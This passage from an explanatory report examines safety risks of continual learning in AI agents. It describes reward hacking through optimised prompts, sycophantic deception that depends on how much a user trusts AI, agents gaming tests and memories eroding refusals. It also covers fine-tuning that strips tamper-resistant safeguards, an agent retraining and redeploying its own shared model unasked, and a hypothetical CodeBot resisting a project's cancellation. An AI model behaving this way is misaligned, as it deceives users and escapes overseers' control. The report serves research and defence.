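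Clymer and colleagues then object to their own argument. A misaligned system passes testing only if it also looks aligned, and that combination is unusual too. Drift would favour it only if there were many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and they know of no experiment that has tested this. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that its developers did not train to be harmless or honest. Its written reasoning appears to be mostly benign, but if the hypothesis were right, it should show more misalignment than other models.

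They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own tendency to drift and its own chance of being caught. Drift was surprisingly slow, because testing removed the fastest drifters first. But when the starting population had fewer stable agents, much more misalignment accumulated before drift slowed. In a small experiment with real models, Llama-70B hardly drifted, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless in practice.

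A reader's comment published with the essay by Clymer and colleagues disputes what drift would look like. Fine-tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant, so the commenter argues that damage to that fine-tuning should bring back behaviour like the base model's. That behaviour might be bad, but it would probably be incoherent and not directed at a harmful goal. If a system instead becomes coherently bad because its training rewards finishing tasks, the commenter would not call that drift, since the developers have trained it towards something other than alignment.

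The evidence partly supports this reply. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* mentions that training on a small collection of web text turned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a base model. The weakened refusals in Cao's models also look more like a lost habit than a new goal. Emergent misalignment fits less well, because the answers are coherent and often malicious. But it doesn't support the drift hypothesis either, since equally long training on secure code did not cause it. So far, the content of the training data seems to matter more than the number of times the model changes.

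### What a developer loses when a system learns in use

In the usual cycle, safety training can come near the end, and no later training undoes it until the developer decides to update the model. When a system learns in use, the developer loses this protection as well as control over the training data, because the latest training always comes from the system's users and tasks.

Screening this material would help, but harmful lessons are not always visible in it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers. They threw out every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, even though a person checking them would have seen only numbers.

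Learning after a test can make the result outdated and can also make later tests misleading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines security researchers discussing software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons. CodeBot could become better at exploiting such flaws, so an earlier finding that it had little ability to do so would no longer be true. It might also learn to behave more cautiously in conversations that resemble tests, which would make even a new test misleading.

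Developers could repeat the tests after every update, but Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* argues that current safety evaluations cost too much for this. A system that learns from everything could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Chan suggests some cheaper checks, such as running classifiers on the system's activity while people use it and checking that its behaviour stays consistent where it should. For example, a driverless car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and testers can check this even after the laws change. Chan expects that such checks would not be enough by themselves.

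The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift, and automatically re-evaluating the model if it exceeds that limit. It would also require logs of what the model learned, so that investigators could work out how its behaviour changed. The limit would need to be based on direct measurements of behaviour, because the distance between a model's old and new weights predicts forgetting poorly.

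### Testing the whole course of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system may change as it learns, as well as how it behaves at release. Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through long simulated histories of use, some with typical users and others with attackers. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off, measure the copy's abilities and tendencies, and then switch learning back on. The pause prevents the copy from learning from the test.

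With enough histories, evaluators could estimate how often typical use leads to unsafe behaviour and how easily an attacker could cause it. For CodeBot, they could simulate six months of users objecting to refusals and count how many copies began to help with malware. They would then use the same records to train a predictive monitor, which would forecast how a particular deployed copy was likely to change and how uncertain the forecast was. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is more practical than a full test after every learning step, because a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user would need far too many tests.

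They identify two problems that could defeat the method. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. If a difference of 0.001 between two copies doubled with every session, it would exceed 1 after ten sessions. The other is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into one depending on its early experience. Simulations that all led to one pattern would not show what the others were like. A single example is enough to show that a system has either problem, but showing that it has neither is much harder.

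The simulations also have to be realistic, but months of use are hard to imitate because each event should follow from what the system did earlier. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the order in which users disclose things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. It also warns that a simulated user's distress or dependence does not show what would happen to a real person. Simulations are therefore better at showing whether CodeBot stops refusing than whether a companion chatbot harms its users.

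Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend first studying the memory features that products already have, then using the results to design systems that are easier to predict. For example, a developer could choose an update rule that makes small differences shrink instead of grow, or add an automatic switch that pauses or reverses learning. This is a research plan, and nobody yet knows how common chaos or multiple stable patterns are in real systems.

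### Monitoring the mechanism behind the behaviour

Researchers could instead check whether the internal mechanism behind a safe behaviour survives each update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected instead of giving the car another driving test. If researchers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might detect a change before it appeared in the model's answers. The group acknowledges that the tools are not ready, because existing methods mostly describe a model that doesn't change.

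Cao and colleagues took a small step towards it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the probes unchanged to the model's fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions. A monitor of this kind could therefore keep flagging harmful requests after an update that had weakened the model's refusals.

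At the last token before the answer begins, by contrast, the median separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, the separation had fallen to 50% after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 45%. Compliance with harmful requests had by then risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points, so a developer watching the probe would have had a warning before most of the increase.

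The probes were less reliable on requests from other sources. At the end of the request, they flagged only 27% to 51% of unfamiliar harmful requests, even in the original models. The same reading also meant different things in different models, so developers would have to calibrate the monitor for each one. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, while a product such as Composer uses reinforcement learning.

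A model's internal activity before an update may help to predict the update's effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activity, already present before fine-tuning, that carry broad misalignment. The researchers tested two ways of limiting training with these directions. Removing them from the model's activity throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight updates reduced it only to 26.6%.

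## Learning through memory and context instead of weights

Freezing a model's weights doesn't stop the system around it from learning, because an agent can still save what it learns as notes and tools.

### One agent's week

Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, joins a new team on Monday with its weights frozen. A programmer corrects it for running tests on the live database, so it saves a note to use the test database. On Wednesday another programmer asks for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at set points, such as when someone records a change to the code. The hook would send the project's local settings files to a server, and the programmer wants it to be the team's standard. CodeBot saves the procedure as a skill, a set of instructions for a recurring job. On Friday it writes a small program to unpack an archive and keeps the program as a tool.

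The weights on Friday evening are identical to Monday's, but the agent behaves differently the following week.

| What CodeBot saved | What happens the following week | What a reviewer would have to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Note | It uses the test database without a reminder | Nothing hidden |
| Skill | Someone asks for the usual hooks, and it installs one that sends out settings files, which may contain passwords | One bad step in a useful procedure |
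| Tool | It unpacks an archive that someone built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer | A safety check that is missing |

Anyone with access to the team's files can read all three, but only a reader who knows about security is likely to spot the problem with the tool. The hook is an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and the archive resembles a test case from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

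### Four ways to become less safe

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to undesirable or harmful results, even without an attacker. They tested agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps the surrounding program runs).

To test memory, the researchers used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through a set of ordinary software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had learned. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those summaries. To test workflow, they ran an optimiser for 20 rounds to improve how a different agent solved harmless programming exercises. In the best workflow, the agent made three independent attempts and combined them. The researchers also tried adding a short warning to each agent's instructions.

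| Changed part | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Warning the memory agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped, but refusals stayed well below their original level. The new workflow looked harmless, but its final step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

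An agent can also learn from memory to please people at their expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best past ratings against the user's or the company's interests in more than 60% of cases. They never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to elicit this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

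The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own history. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

Changes to the model itself were more gradual. When models trained on tasks they had made up themselves, safety declined steadily over 200 training steps, and every model tested ended up less safe. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

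To test tool reuse, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool. The second was similar but needed more care. On average, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The 65.5% average doesn't measure how much reuse added to the danger, because an agent writing new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

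Agents were even worse at vetting other people's code. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the samples. Telling agents to check each project's safety first increased that rate to 69.0%, but almost a third still got through.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

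Later studies found similar problems with memory and skills. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave models a store of memories meant to represent the result of earlier bad learning. The models gave unsafe answers substantially less often when asked the same questions without these memories. The problem persisted with A-MEM, a more realistic memory system.

Mao and colleagues tracked skills from the tasks that produced them to the tasks that reused them. They built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks in each alternated between blocks of malicious requests and related harmless work, and the agent could update its skills after each block. Between tasks, the researchers erased everything except the skill library. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session, so any harm there had to come from a saved skill.

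The researchers tested 21 combinations of four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with different methods for learning skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Learning made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it also made them more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17. A developer who compared the methods only by usefulness would miss the increase in malicious tasks completed.

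These results are for agents under attack, since half of the tasks they learned from were malicious. The agents also all ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the 21 combinations are weak evidence of how other models would do.

Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, checks each skill twice. When the agent writes a skill, one component looks for unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them, without adding anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk, and it retires those that have repeatedly led to harm. In tests on the OpenClaw agent, SafeEvolve cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A second version, which tries each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, reduced the rate of harm by 16 percentage points and lowered usefulness by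 at most 1.3 points.

Allowing only deletions resembles Gordon's safe changes to a rover's plan, where deleting an action can only remove possible behaviour. But it doesn't provide the same guarantee, because deleting a sentence from a skill may remove a precaution.

Checking skills one at a time also has limits. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that tools that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. An agent that keeps whatever helps it finish tasks may also gradually discard its safety tools because they slow it down.

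### Learning by rewriting the instructions

Despite these problems, text has an advantage over weights, because people can read a bad lesson and remove it. Some researchers therefore want agents to store as much of what they learn as possible in text, including what they would normally learn through reinforcement learning.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested a way to do this. They used a program called GEPA to improve a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that it reads before each request. The procedure is roughly:

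1. The model attempts a batch of tasks using the current prompt, and a reward function scores its answers.
2. A second model reads the tasks, answers and scores, and proposes a better prompt.
3. The program tests the new prompt on other examples and keeps the best versions.
4. The cycle repeats.

The prompt replaces the weights θ, and each rewrite of the prompt replaces a gradient step. If the reward function has a loophole, the second model will probably describe in the prompt how to exploit it, because the first model has to follow that description.

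Biddulph and Carroll gave the method three deliberately flawed reward functions. The first rewarded following hints that pointed to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. The second rewarded agreeing with the false beliefs of users who had trusted AI advice in the past, but not with those of sceptical users. The third rewarded confidence about faulty word puzzles, because an automated grader marked down answers that admitted mistakes.

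In the second setting, the optimised prompt told the model to look through its memory of the user, then debunk the belief if the user checked facts or consulted professionals, and confirm it if the user followed advice blindly. In their written reasoning, models trained on the same task with reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned the user's trust. In all three settings, prompts that produced frequent cheating usually described the cheating, and did so more consistently than the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning.

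The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions to cheat. This generally reduced cheating and improved performance on the real task, because the useful advice remained. In a few cases the remaining text still encouraged some cheating indirectly.

A readable prompt can also fail to reveal a problem, because the prompt need not mention cheating if the model already cheats without instructions. This happened in an early version of the word puzzles, where the model often left out the self-criticism it had been asked for, even before optimisation began. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends testing the model's behaviour as well as reading its prompt.

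### How much performance text gives up

In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the prompt optimiser examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, and prompt optimisation makes a few large changes rather than the many small ones made by gradient descent.

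*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes the weights. The systems learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. The table shows the changes in score. The third method in it keeps a collection of separate functions and has a model choose which to use.

| Method | Tool use | Finance | Biology | Earlier tasks, after learning biology |
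| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA (one prompt) | +1.07 | +30.48 | +4.59 | −11.82 |
| GRPO (weights) | +10.28 | +39.46 | +20.58 | −8.32 |
| Collection of functions | +8.60 | +44.58 | +19.52 | −0.31 |

GEPA learned less than GRPO at every stage and forgot more. So learning stored in text can also be lost, since an optimiser that rewrites a single prompt for biology may drop or contradict the prompt's advice on finance. The collection of functions came close to GRPO on two tasks, beat it on the third and forgot almost nothing. This suggests much of GEPA's disadvantage comes from putting everything in a single prompt. However, a larger collection would give people more to read.

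Developers can also combine learning through context with learning through weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* puts lessons about a particular task in the prompt, so that training needs to change the weights less. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the combination needed as little as a third of the data, ended with up to 70% less KL divergence from the original model, and forgot less. Developers still can't read the remaining weight changes, so they would need to test them.

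### Whether text is enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay by HunterJay, argues that notes and ordinary retraining are enough for most jobs. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories, which it always keeps in its context, and longer documentation, which it looks up when needed. Every few months the developer releases a better model, which takes over the notes and condenses them.

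HunterJay estimates how long a model's space for memories would last. Suppose the model can read 1 million tokens at a time and needs half of them for its current task, leaving 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each, it fills the space in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days.

This depends on the agent summarising well, because raw experience takes far more room than summaries. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, 1 million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Current products also leave much less space for memories than HunterJay assumes. Claude Code loads 25 kilobytes of notes at the start of a session, which is roughly 6,000 tokens of English and less than one day's memories at the higher rate.

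HunterJay thinks current models are poor at choosing what to write down and proposes training them to do it better. A model would finish a task and write notes, a fresh copy would use those notes on other tasks, and the reward would depend on how well both did. HunterJay has not tested this, and acknowledges that a penalty for long notes could push models towards dense notes that are hard to read. Such notes would undermine the main safety advantage of text, which is that people can read it.

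In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that notes can't replace the kind of learning that turns a 15-year-old into an expert by 35. Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read, and predicts that it could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

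The argument depends on the fixed number of layers in a language model. The model passes the text through these layers for each new token, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A person who studies for weeks changes the connections in their brain, so matrices become familiar and the person can move on to the next idea. A model with frozen weights has to work through the whole chain of ideas again for every token, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers.

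One commenter replied that a model can write its conclusions down and read them back, so the number of layers doesn't limit how many steps it can take in total. The commenter added that, with enough training, the model might learn to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that the textbook already contains good explanations. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test but thought that future ones might pass. They also doubted that automating AI research would require concepts as new as linear algebra would be to the model in the test.

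The two sides disagree less than they seem to. HunterJay accepts that notes supply information, while gains in intelligence come only with the next model. Byrnes accepts that a model can do a lot by recombining concepts it already has. He suggests that someone who had read code around the clock for 100 years could do many day-long programming jobs without learning anything new. They still disagree about how many jobs need new concepts before the next model arrives.

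*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), the most direct comparison so far, gives some support to each side. It tested eight learning methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model moved between unrelated subjects, methods that changed only its prompt learned quickly but lost most of their gains at the next subject. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing outdated facts. But when an agent did a series of related tasks and its own actions changed the situation, an editable playbook and fine-tuning both beat the untrained model, however long the series.

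The last case is closest to CodeBot's job, so it supports HunterJay's position. The other cases suggest that prompts alone are not enough, although larger models may write better notes than Qwen3-8B. None of these tests required a model to master a new field, so they don't settle Byrnes's main claim.

Which jobs require weight changes matters for safety. If HunterJay is right about office work and most programming, companies could keep the weights frozen between tested releases for those jobs without losing much. They would have a stronger reason to let the weights change for research that needs new concepts. HunterJay also points out that shortening the gap between releases from 50 days to an hour would in effect produce weight-based continual learning, and Cursor's five-hour cycle is already close to that.

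### Values that an agent writes down

Readable notes can change an agent's aims as well as its methods. Suppose CodeBot's training taught it to follow instructions and to protect users' work, and a user tells it to delete the only backup of a project. CodeBot may look for a principle behind both aims and conclude that the project's survival matters most. If it saves that conclusion in its notes, every later session starts from it. When a manager cancels the project a month later, CodeBot has a reason to resist, although nobody trained it to.

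Reflection of this kind can also improve values, as when people extend their moral concern to animals, but developers can't easily predict where it will lead. It may also be rare, since an agent might reflect only on how to do its job, or its training might give it values that remain stable when it thinks about them. The service agent that learned to give refunds drew a broad lesson from one event, but the lesson was about how to get good ratings, not about what to value.

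A reviewer could catch CodeBot's new principle if it were stated plainly, but it would be harder to notice if it were spread across small notes such as "ask twice before deleting anything" and "the team often regrets cancelling work". Each note is sensible advice for a programmer, but together they may lead the agent to the same conclusion in a later session. Reviewers therefore need to read the notes as a whole and test how the agent behaves with them.

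Shared memory can spread such a change. If 50 copies of CodeBot use the same notes, one copy's conclusion can reach the other 49 the next time they load the notes. Some values also spread more easily than others. An agent that wants to influence the future has a reason to pass that aim on to other agents, while an agent that prefers tidy code has much less reason to pass on its preference. Something similar has already happened through people, with some chatbot personas persuading users to post prompts online that bring out the same persona in other people's chats.

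Storing what a system learns as text can be riskier than storing it in weights, in that text can spread more easily. A large model's weights are a very large file that companies guard closely, whereas a few pages of notes are easy to copy and may work with a different model.

Operators can reduce the risk by giving each agent its own memory and reviewing notes before other agents can use them, though this also slows the spread of useful lessons. Operators can also record where each note came from, as SafeEvolve does for skills, so that they can trace a bad one. Deleting the original note may not be enough, because other agents may already have reworded the same idea in their own notes.

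## Who else can retrain the model

Most limits on weights, like reviews of an agent's notes, work only while somebody keeps applying them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can drop a KL penalty, unfreeze a layer, or train without the step that moves the weights back into a certified region. A restriction can therefore fail if outsiders have the weights, if an agent can reach its own weights, or if the developer no longer wants the restriction.

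### Outsiders with a copy of the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, run and retrain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to illustrate the control these developers give up. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it can't recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also switch off any filter supplied with the model, and OpenAI can't monitor how they use it.

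Safeguards for open models therefore have to be in the weights. Refusal training changes the weights, but a little fine-tuning can undo it, sometimes by accident. Tamper-resistant safeguards are designed to survive further training, ideally thousands of gradient steps, or at least to make removing them expensive. This is plausible because how a model responds to training depends on its weights. Bakman and colleagues, for example, made models whose good behaviour collapsed after one gradient step.

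RepNoise and TAR are two of the best-known attempts. RepNoise trains a model until its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise, so that later training has little to recover. The RepNoise paper reports that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR scrambles the model's activity on dangerous topics in a similar way, then simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to withstand them. The TAR paper reports resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

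Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that both claims were too strong. They repeated the RepNoise test five times with the original model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the fine-tuning examples with a different random seed each time. At two of the learning rates, the worst run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. The published result was within the range they found, so it was accurate for one ordering of the data, but an attacker can try other orderings. TAR also failed under some seeds, and small changes to the fine-tuning settings or the format of the test questions could make either safeguard look much weaker.

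Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should say exactly what a safeguard withstands, as makers of safes do. For example, a TL-15 rating means a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

Later tests support their scepticism. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had special defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant and useful answers. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR reduced the highest score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected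 one.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. One of them, Booster, cut the model Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings. It did much less for another model and failed against the full attack. Such defences may therefore be more useful against careless fine-tuning than against a determined attacker.

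### Keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge that it still has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge at all. They worked with biology facts that are harmless in themselves but serve as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

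1. A program checks each training document against a list of terms and keeps documents with few or no matches. This passes about 92% of documents without further review.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and removes those it classifies as dangerous.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. For the main part of training, the researchers used a stricter version that removed everything the first stage had flagged.

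Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models whose training data had been filtered to remove a subject knew much less about it and showed no overall loss on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. That is encouraging for systems that keep learning, because ordinary work on other subjects may not bring the knowledge back by accident.

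However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in their input. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's activity when the subject comes up, largely prevented this, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. This is a serious gap for an agent that learns in use, because its memory and search tools bring in outside information. If its weights also change, it may absorb that information permanently.

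Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that removing a whole field of science can provide lasting protection, whereas removing toxic text does not durably prevent toxic output. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering is also difficult for computer security, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

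Two 2026 studies looked for stronger versions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens as well as whole documents from the training data. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a leading method of "unlearning", which suppresses knowledge after training. Filtering's advantage grew with model size.

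Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with deliberate suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents in the wrong direction:

θ' = θ + cη∇L

L is the loss on the medical text. The plus sign makes the step increase the loss, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. The factor c, which was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest, makes the step longer than an ordinary one. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

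| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after document filtering alone, and suppression did little damage to general abilities. But restoring it took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion that the model originally trained on. These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical text is a different target from answering questions about a narrow subject. The models were also small, and nobody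 yet knows whether the trend continues at the size of leading systems.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on how much skill it takes. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how a non-expert used a coding agent to undo the data filtering in an open biology model in a weekend, although GovAI considers the risk of misuse from that model low. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful retraining sufficiently difficult.

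### An agent that retrains its own model

A company that runs an open model on its own computers can use it for several jobs. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the security firm Irregular, describes a test in which the same model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained.

The application translated ordinary requests, such as adding a column to a table, into commands in "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented. At first it got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, testing tools, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model.

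The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the new version. The new version then ran both the application and later sessions of the coding agent. No one had told the agent to fine-tune or replace the model, but the instruction had specified only the result, and fine-tuning is a standard way to improve a model.

Whether agents proposed fine-tuning depended heavily on their surroundings. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely to when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

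In one demonstration, this kind of retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. In another, the model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model. An agent that checked its work only by running kelp queries would not have noticed either change.

Irregular shows that an agent can retrain itself during routine work, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in companies. The researchers chose a fault that better training could fix and gave the agent access to everything it needed. Many companies may not give a maintenance agent that much access, and others may have documentation that makes retraining unnecessary. As a security firm, Irregular also has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, the agent needed no hostile aim or unusual tools, so a company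 with a similar set-up has good reason to take the result seriously.

Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on how people test and approve the modified version. If CodeBot ran on an open model, for instance, its operator could let it edit the team's code but not the file that holds the model's weights. CodeBot could propose a retrained model, but a person would have to put it into service.

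Removing the training software would not be enough to keep a model's weights fixed. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small model without writing a training program. Astra directly edited about 130,000 of the model's roughly 0.8 billion weights (0.016%), and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. One critic objected that Astra had taken the same steps as a human researcher would. That affects how impressive the result is, but an operator who wants the weights to stay fixed has to block those steps whether a person or an AI takes them.

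Operators also have to make sure that agents can't get around their permissions. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) says that AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained.

### A developer whose rivals drop the restriction

A developer that keeps its weights secret and its agents contained may still drop a restriction on learning to keep up with competitors. This matters most for agents that learn freely, through weight updates that have no set limits and that people can't interpret.

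At first, companies might keep such agents in-house because the risks are obvious. They might give a few trusted partners access for difficult work such as cancer research. Other customers would get frozen versions, each tested before release, and agents that learn through readable notes. But once the methods for free learning became widely known, someone would probably publish an open agent that used them. If it did customers' jobs much better than the restricted products, companies that had held back would be under pressure to release their own.

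There might not be long to prepare, because Hossain and colleagues note that leading open models trail closed ones by only several months. Regulators could unintentionally add to the pressure by objecting to companies using much more capable systems internally than they sell.

The argument depends mainly on how much better the freely learning agents would be. If HunterJay is right about most jobs, the pressure will be weak. If Byrnes is right, the agents' advantage may be largest in research that needs new concepts, and companies could serve that smaller market through supervised access instead of releasing the agents to everyone.

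Frequent tested releases, like Cursor's, would also weaken the pressure, because they give customers some of the benefit of learning from use. But competition could erode this safeguard too, by shortening the release cycle and leaving less time for testing. Customers who need predictable behaviour, such as hospitals, may prefer slower releases, and legal duties on companies that modify models could make uncontrolled learning less attractive.

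Freely learning agents would still be dangerous if a company used them only internally. They could change in unexpected ways while working on the company's own software and research, and outsiders would have less chance to notice. The company would therefore need the same tests and permissions for internal agents as for products.

### What each restriction depends on

| Restriction | Condition for it to hold | Who could end it |
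| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties on weight changes, frozen layers and certified regions | The weights stay secret | Anyone with a copy |
| Filters and monitoring around the model | The weights stay secret | Anyone who runs their own copy |
| Frozen weights beneath a working agent | The agent has no permission to change or replace them | An agent that gets access, or a person who grants it |
| Compulsory review of an agent's notes and tools | The agent can't bypass the review | An agent that gets access, or a person who grants it |
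| Keeping freely learning agents off the market | Developers able to build them agree to hold back | Any one of those developers |

Data filtering is a partial exception, because it still offers some protection after the weights become public. Keeping the weights secret also depends on what an agent is permitted to do, since an agent with enough access could copy them out of the company. Any agreement between developers would have to include those that publish weights, because nobody could recall a freely learning agent once people had downloaded it.

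## Shaping behaviour through the training objective

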